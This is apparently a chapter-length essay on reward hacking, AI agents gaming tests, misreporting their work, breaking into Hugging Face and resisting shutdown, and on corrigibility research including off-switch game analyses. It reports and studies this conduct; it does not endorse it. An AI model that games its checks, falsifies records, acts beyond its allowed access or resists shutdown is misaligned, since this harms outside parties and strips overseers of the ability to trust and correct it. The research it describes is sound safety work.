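The agents in the office experiment broke rules mainly to finish a job, and their own survival was rarely a factor. The second view would predict this, since a system scored on finishing jobs may use any means that works. The danger of such reward hacking depends on whether it becomes more or less common as systems improve, and on whether it ever leads a system to act against people.

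### The boat that never finished

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

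OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability because it assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the agent was an excellent racer, but anyone who watched it play could see the problem.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's account, suggested having people demonstrate the task or judge the agent's play. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a reward learned by a neural network could give high scores to behaviour that serves no reasonable goal.

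### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied that danger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models as proxies on 90,000 of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one that scored highest.

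True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. For the method that keeps the best of $n$ answers, the gain in true quality followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

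Drawing more answers increases $d$ very slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 draws to about 3.2 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. If quality peaked at 1,000 draws, the formula implies that losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion draws. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step starts from where the last one ended, but it also has to move the model further to produce the same gain or loss.

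Better proxies reduced the problem. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised true quality, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not make the problem worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak quality at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy score and true quality.

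This counts against the idea that a more capable system will always exploit its measure more. But the researchers compared only two model sizes, and both models could only write answers, so they had no way to interfere with the scoring.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much a developer gains by collecting more comparisons. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, even the best of $2M$ answers is likely to be only moderately better than average. In their model, the gain over an average answer can be at most

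$$\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$$

standard deviations, assuming that every answer in the data could be used for every prompt. That is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. The amount of optimisation that the data can support, measured by $D_{\text{KL}}$, also grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A developer who optimises beyond that point risks making the answers worse.

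The theory, like one of the theorems about catastrophic objectives, assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Real reward models can generalise from one answer to another, so Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted pattern on them, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Generalisation may still have improved the results overall, but it did not remove the diminishing returns.

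### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

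OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

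A small change in the weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. Raising the weight on user ratings from 30% to 35% of the total would put the flattering answer ahead.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
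| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, even if both signals stay as accurate as before.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. Before the launch, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as their ratings. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

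The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, so it misses cases where someone may be pleased with a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month.

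The update could harm people because the model had learned to give them what they rewarded, not because it was trying to overcome their resistance. Many people enjoyed the behaviour that was bad for them, which shows that people can be poor judges of a system's behaviour even when they are free to stop it.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

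In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

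The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

To see why the figures differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers leave those five tasks out. The last figure rests on only five tasks. When METR left out cheating, it lost all its data for several of its most informative long tasks, and it does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

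The result suggests that reward hacking may be growing as models become more capable, but it does not cleanly measure a trend, because METR can count only the cheating it detects and believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects the rate. In the office experiment, by contrast, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, never took the shortcut.

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to become more serious as models improve. They describe a progression in how models do it:

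- A model adds features that graders tend to like, such as length or politeness.
- It invents reasoning to go with an answer it has guessed.
- It exploits the blind spots of a particular grader.
- It tampers with the tests, tools or records on which the grading depends.

This progression is a hypothesis, but it could explain why larger models did not exploit reward models more than smaller ones in 2022. A model that can only write answers cannot do the last kind of hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was working on a computer, where it could sometimes access the tests and their source code.

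### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, discovered a way to message one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

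METR thinks the agents launched the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data without completing the task, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They looked for a general way to fool this check, and that search led to the attack. As far as METR knows, the check did not exist, so the agents could have passed with the data they already had.

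METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. OpenAI later invited outside investigators to study the incident and wrote its own report, drawing partly on their work.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' private reasoning as well as their messages. They relied heavily on AI systems, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records, so their numbers are approximate and their account of the agents' motive is an interpretation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they noted in it any removal that was important to their conclusions.

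The intrusion is the clearest case so far of a flawed measure leading AI agents to harm people outside the organisation that ran them. The agents attacked Hugging Face because it had information that might help them score well, not out of hostility, much as the data centre takes the farmers' river water because it needs it.

Some of the agents' other behaviour comes closer to treating overseers as an obstacle. The agents tried to falsify records of their work so that the scorer would not disqualify them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. They were trying to deceive a judge they thought was automated, but people use the same records to find out what an agent has done. The agents would have had the same reason to falsify the records for a human reader.

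In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get. The same evidence also shows that circumstances mattered a lot. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. In the office experiment, agents also broke the rules far more often when the official procedure was blocked.

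### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat during training could change how a model behaves in other situations. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests that the models could exploit. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

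Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe that study and reproduce its main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They gave the model 103 programming problems with tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions contained hints about ways to pass without solving the problem. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly 100% of the time by the end of training.

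The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model learned that its company was about to introduce a system that could detect misbehaving AI, and it had the information to stop this by blackmail. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could falsely accuse a human colleague of breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the AI's role. An AI judge also rated eight kinds of misconduct in a wide range of conversations. The researchers averaged the ten results into a single score, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour.

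Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Nothing in the training rewarded blackmail or false accusations. These results are the most direct experimental evidence that a flawed measure can lead a system to act against people, although the people were fictional and the researchers had set up the training to produce cheating.

Anthropic found that it could greatly reduce the spread by changing the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. In one version, Jose and Stastny told the model to care only about passing the tests, and added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

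The persona selection model would explain why permission to cheat makes a model better behaved in the same way that it explains the results with insecure code. Cheating when it is forbidden suggests a character who breaks rules, while an obedient assistant would cheat if given permission.

The remedy does not always work. Jose and Stastny mention that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results and found that the new wording had no measurable benefit for the models they tested. The wording can also make a model learn to cheat faster, and developers can use it only in training that they control.

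### Beliefs that did not last through training

Jose and Stastny tested whether teaching a model in advance that cheating was acceptable would reduce the damage from later training, even without special instructions. They generated about 56,000 documents, including imitation news articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained Llama on these documents and then gave it the same programming tasks.

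The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that opinion in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents.

| Training before the programming tasks | Misbehaviour score after learning to cheat, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|
| No documents | 0.25 to 0.36 |
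| Documents presenting cheating as acceptable | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Every run with the documents scored worse than every run without them, though there were only four runs with them and five without. Part of the difference existed before the programming tasks began, because the documents alone had made the model more likely to misbehave in the blackmail test. The gap remained when the researchers excluded that test.

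A second experiment showed that documents can influence what a model learns later. The researchers generated about 19,000 documents saying that AI systems that cheat on tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to cheat appealed to consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to cheat without the documents did not have this effect.

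Jose and Stastny think the documents could create a new association but could not override an old one. A model has presumably learned from a vast amount of human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and 56,000 documents may be too few to change that. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents even strengthened the association. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, and much larger or better-designed collections of documents might work.

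The result also shows a limit of checking a model by asking what it thinks. Before this model learned to cheat, it gave nearly all the answers its trainers wanted, but those answers were a poor predictor of how it would change.

### Finding and repairing the failures

Many of these failures have known fixes. A programmer could award the boat points for progress round the course. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and promised to test for flattery before future launches. When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their programming tasks without the weaknesses, the models did not learn to cheat or behave worse. On this evidence, LeCun could fairly say that flawed objectives need correcting like other engineering mistakes.

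METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had noticed, recorded and shared it. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something more serious, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its private reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there.

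This reassurance would weaken if future models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection instead of improving. METR considers this plausible because OpenAI had reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR thinks outsiders would need extensive access to a company's internal systems to tell which had happened.

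Flaws also take time to fix, and they can cause harm in the meantime. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the flattery, and its agents had been exchanging messages for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face. Developers would therefore prefer training that reduces the damage from flaws they haven't found yet.

### Training against many plausible rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) propose such a method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Ordinary training treats the proxy as the true reward. Their method instead considers every reward function that has a chosen correlation $r$ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, an existing way of acting that is known to be tolerable. It then trains the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

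If the true reward is one of those considered, the agent's improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the gain in the average proxy score, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. Both gains are in standard deviations. The first term is the benefit of raising a score related to the true reward. The second subtracts the most harm that could occur in the part of the true reward the proxy doesn't capture.

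| | Gain in proxy score, $m$ | Change in behaviour, $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed result if $r=0.9$ | Guaranteed result if $r=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild optimisation | 1 | 2 | 0.46 | −0.52 |
| Strong optimisation | 2 | 20 | 0.06 | −2.87 |

Strong optimisation of a good proxy doubles the gain in score but removes most of the guaranteed benefit. If the proxy is poor, even mild optimisation could leave people worse off than before. An agent trained on this formula has a reason to stop before its behaviour becomes too unfamiliar.

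Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and tomato watering, and on a language model trained with a reward model. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy included infections and the strictness of restrictions but left out political costs, which had a large weight in the true reward. Their method gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalised unfamiliar behaviour, and competitive results on the true reward.

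They also compared it with a common remedy that combines several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Combining models brought only a limited improvement in the language-model test, but a developer could use both approaches by making the combined models the proxy in the new method.

A developer using the method has to choose the correlation $r$ without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. If the developer assumes a correlation of 0.9 and the real figure is 0.4, the guarantee does not hold.

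The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, which would almost certainly exclude a break-in at another company. In theory, the agent should never try such behaviour, because there is no limit to how low the reward for it could be. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unfamiliar each action is, and the researchers suspect that theirs may have failed to recognise some rare events.

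## Whether a goal compatible with human interests can be specified

Better training can limit the damage from a flawed measure, but developers still have to work out what the measure should have been. The obvious remedy is to write down what people want and add whatever turns out to be missing.

Suppose a care home installs an AI agent that controls its doors, staff rota, medicine orders and admissions. The manager tells it to keep the residents safe, and it measures safety by counting injuries. Whenever she sees a plan she dislikes, she adds a clause to the instruction.

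| Instruction so far | A plan that still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Keep the residents safe | Lock them in their rooms, away from the stairs |
| ...without confining them | Order sedatives, so that they stay in bed |
| ...or drugging them without consent | Send them false warnings of ice on the paths |
| ...or deceiving them | Cancel dances, outings and visits from children with colds |
| ...or taking away things they enjoy | Refuse to admit anyone frail |

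Each clause rules out one kind of plan, and the agent moves on to the best remaining plan, still ranking plans only by injuries. The manager gets what she wants once she has excluded every bad plan that ranks above the good ones, but she may not learn of a bad plan until the agent carries it out.

The clauses can also do harm. If a resident with dementia walks towards a busy road at night, someone needs to stop her, but the ban on confinement forbids it. An exception for emergencies would need a definition of an emergency, and an agent that counts injuries would score best under a very broad one.

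*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) recounts Yudkowsky's example of a badly specified wish. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie throws her out of the building. Wishing for her to be alive as well wouldn't be enough, since she could survive with terrible burns. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture every judgement a person would make about such outcomes, but he doesn't expect it to be short.

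Patching works better for a machine with a narrow job. A lift can hurt people in only a few ways, and engineers have had a long time to discover them. An agent that can order medicines, write messages and change the rota has many more options, and a more capable agent would find plans that nobody had thought to forbid.

### What language models changed

If asked to keep the residents safe, a current language model would usually understand that the manager doesn't want them locked up. Barnett argues that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. He directs this argument at Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

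Barnett separates two tasks. One is to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person. The other is to make an AI pursue the outcomes the function rates highly. He thinks MIRI used to present both as hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than expected. GPT-4 usually did what users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as the function.

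According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. MIRI's 2017 research agenda made a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't make them object to contraceptives. An AI could similarly understand what its makers intended without being motivated by it.

Barnett has good evidence that MIRI also worried about the first task, specifying the goal. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up flooding the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. A modern language model would probably avoid that failure of specification. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early.

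The two sides disagree more about the past than the present, because Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. One remaining question is how accurate a model's judgements need to be. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand that they be much better than a human's. That standard may be enough for an agent that chooses among a few sensible plans. But an agent that searches a million plans for the highest score, like the warehouse manager choosing from 10,000 schedules, will probably find some that the model has wrongly scored highly.

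The other question is whether a system that knows what people want will act on it. In the office experiment, agents that took a shortcut to finish the job had usually first opened a document that set out the limits.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Specifying a goal correctly isn't enough to make an AI pursue it. In the CoinRun experiment that Krakovna and Kramar cite, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

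Moving the coin around during training would easily fix the problem in this game. To do the same for an agent that works in the real world, developers would have to know in advance which features of its training happened to coincide with what they wanted.

Developers can also tell a language model what a goal is for, which they couldn't do with the CoinRun agent, and they now use this ability to describe the values they want the model to have.

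### Values written in prose

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a long prose document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have and usually gives reasons for them. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, but Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgement. In the care home, Anthropic would expect Claude to weigh a resident's safety against her freedom and enjoyment, as a good nurse would, without needing a rule against each bad plan.

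This approach uses the understanding that Barnett describes, and it deals well with the manager's problem of listing exceptions, but it can't settle every conflict between people. If a resident wants to keep smoking and her daughter wants the staff to stop her, two readers who accept the same principles could still disagree about what to do.

Training also has to turn the text into behaviour, and the experiments with Claude and Llama suggest that documents alone may do this only partly. The documents made blackmail much less common in Claude but did not eliminate it. They also changed Llama's stated opinions about cheating but did not prevent the damage from later training.

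In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic plans for this kind of failure. It wants Claude, for now, to put supporting human oversight ahead of its other values, because training might have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. This safeguard helps only if training can instil respect for oversight more reliably than it instils the other values.

### Leaving the goal uncertain

A designer could instead leave the system unsure what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. That robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by telling her what it plans to do and letting her decide whether to stop it.

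Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action only if it is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

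The robot gains from waiting only if the person's choice is related to what the action is worth. If a fault cut the power 20% of the time, whatever the robot was doing, waiting to see whether the fault occurred would be worth only 80% of 4, or 3.2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

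$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 - 0.2e\times 20 = 8-12e$$

If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6.8. If she is wrong a third of the time, it is worth 4, the same as acting at once. Above that error rate, the robot estimates that it would serve her better by bypassing her.

This is sometimes the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Deferring would still be worth about 5.4 if a person wrongly stopped the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allowed the bad one only 12% of the time.

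*The Off-Switch Game* calculates the robot's choice when the person can make mistakes, but only under particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and finds that five statistics are always enough to determine the robot's choice.

### When the robot becomes confident

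If a robot is certain that its action is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and $10(1-e)$ from deferring to a person who mistakenly blocks the action with probability $e$. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the person unless $e$ is zero. A robot can have this incentive even when it is not completely certain.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
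|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |

As the robot learns more about what people want, it usually becomes more confident, which weakens its reason to defer. People may benefit if that confidence is justified. Clark cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when a person sometimes chooses badly, a robot can do better for her by acting on her underlying preferences than by always obeying her. But the same reasoning would lead a care-home agent to bypass the manager if it had become wrongly convinced that residents care only about avoiding injuries.

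Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want won't know which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the available evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

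The robot may also have another way to find out what the person wants. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6.8, but it would be worth 7.4 if the robot could disable the switch, read her messages and then decide with a 5% chance of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person is the only source of information about her preferences.

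### Why an uncertain robot might not ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a robot uncertain about what people prefer might not defer to them, because it might not value learning their preferences or might get misleading information when it asks.

The first objection concerns how the robot makes decisions. An agent never expects free information to make it do worse if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might want a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent can prefer not to know, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Even an agent that maximises expected utility can have reason to refuse information if it thinks it might update incorrectly. Neth expects sophisticated agents to allow for this possibility, since perfect updating can require an impractical amount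 of computation and any physical system can malfunction.

Neth explains the second objection with an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one case, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. In another, he is more confident and thinks the range is −10 to 90. Neth then supposes that Rob sometimes mishears Alice's yes as no, or her no as yes.

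| Rob's range for the booking's value | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if he always hears correctly | Chance of mishearing above which he won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The confident Rob still thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel, but he gains so little from asking her that a small amount of noise is enough to deter him. Neth adds that asking might change Alice's preferences. A system built to satisfy people's preferences could then have a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

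Even a perfectly rational person who is heard correctly may not know enough to judge the robot's plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The computer and the code are each equally likely to be either version. Code written for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, which counts as a loss of 5.

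Suppose that running matching code is worth 3 and running old code on the new system is worth −1. If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code might cause a crash, and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected value of 0.5. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user knows that every question is about new code, and the expected value rises to 1.25. An assistant with exactly the user's interests would therefore sometimes act without asking her.

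In this example, better communication would remove the problem. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only matching code, and always asking would be worth 1.5. This may be harder when an AI's plans are too complicated for a person to understand.

These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. The game is also hard to apply to language models in practice. Neth points out that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A developer can't set a language model's uncertainty about human preferences to, say, 20%.

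### Designs that accept correction

Other researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction even if they have the wrong goal. This disposition is called corrigibility. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong proposed four criteria for it in 2015, which Thorstad summarises. A corrigible agent should

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
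- not try to manipulate or deceive them,
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

An agent can satisfy some of these criteria and fail others. The coffee robot that was indifferent to being stopped would obey any order it heard but would have no reason to repair its microphone. The warehouse agent that sent its supervisor a misleading report would fail the second criterion even if it never touched the off switch. An agent that built a successor without an off switch would fail the fourth.

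Soares and colleagues looked for a way to add these properties to an existing objective without otherwise changing the agent's behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several later proposals. One is to give an agent the goal of shutting itself down and make useful work the means of achieving it. Others are to make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, or to limit its objective to a fixed period so that it eventually prefers to stop. The paper notes that many of these ideas are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current systems. It tests a proposal by Thornley that is easier to try.

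### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's theorem implies that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will reliably act on that preference. He therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but to prefer better results to worse ones among runs of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. It should press the button half the time, and then collect the most valuable coin it can reach in the time available.

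Thornley's proposal differs from setting the rewards so that two options are exactly equal. When the coffee robot valued stopping and delivering equally, a small change in how often it spilled the coffee made it prefer one. Thornley's agent would still choose at random if the second coin were worth 5 instead of 4.

Developers can train this behaviour by having the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering what it chose before. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the reward on the $i$th attempt is

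$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coins collected, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen that length. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.9.

Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer runs, since collecting 2 out of 2 earns as much as collecting 4 out of 4. The other factor penalises repetition. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row would earn 0.81 for a fifth perfect long run, but 1.23 for a perfect short one. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose each length half the time.

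In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found that simple agents could learn this in a small grid world. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 new ones. An October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the latest results for two training algorithms. Neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two lengths. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

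| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The new reward made the agents more useful in unfamiliar grid worlds, which the researchers hadn't expected. The ordinary agents did better in the grid worlds they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising those worlds.

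### Paying to influence shutdown

The more important question is whether an agent trained in this way will resist shutdown when it can make shutdown less likely but can't rule it out. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, it will never give anything up to do so. The researchers tested this on four language models using written choices. In one, a model summarising a legal case can spend time on a script that would probably keep it running longer.

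| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 3 | 9 | 35% | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 75% | 5.5 |

Writing the script raises the expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would do it. But the script lowers the score by 2 whenever the shutdown happens, so an agent with no preference about how long it runs should not change the odds of shutdown.

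The table below shows how often the models gave something up to influence their shutdown, in the main test and in a second test where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
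| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

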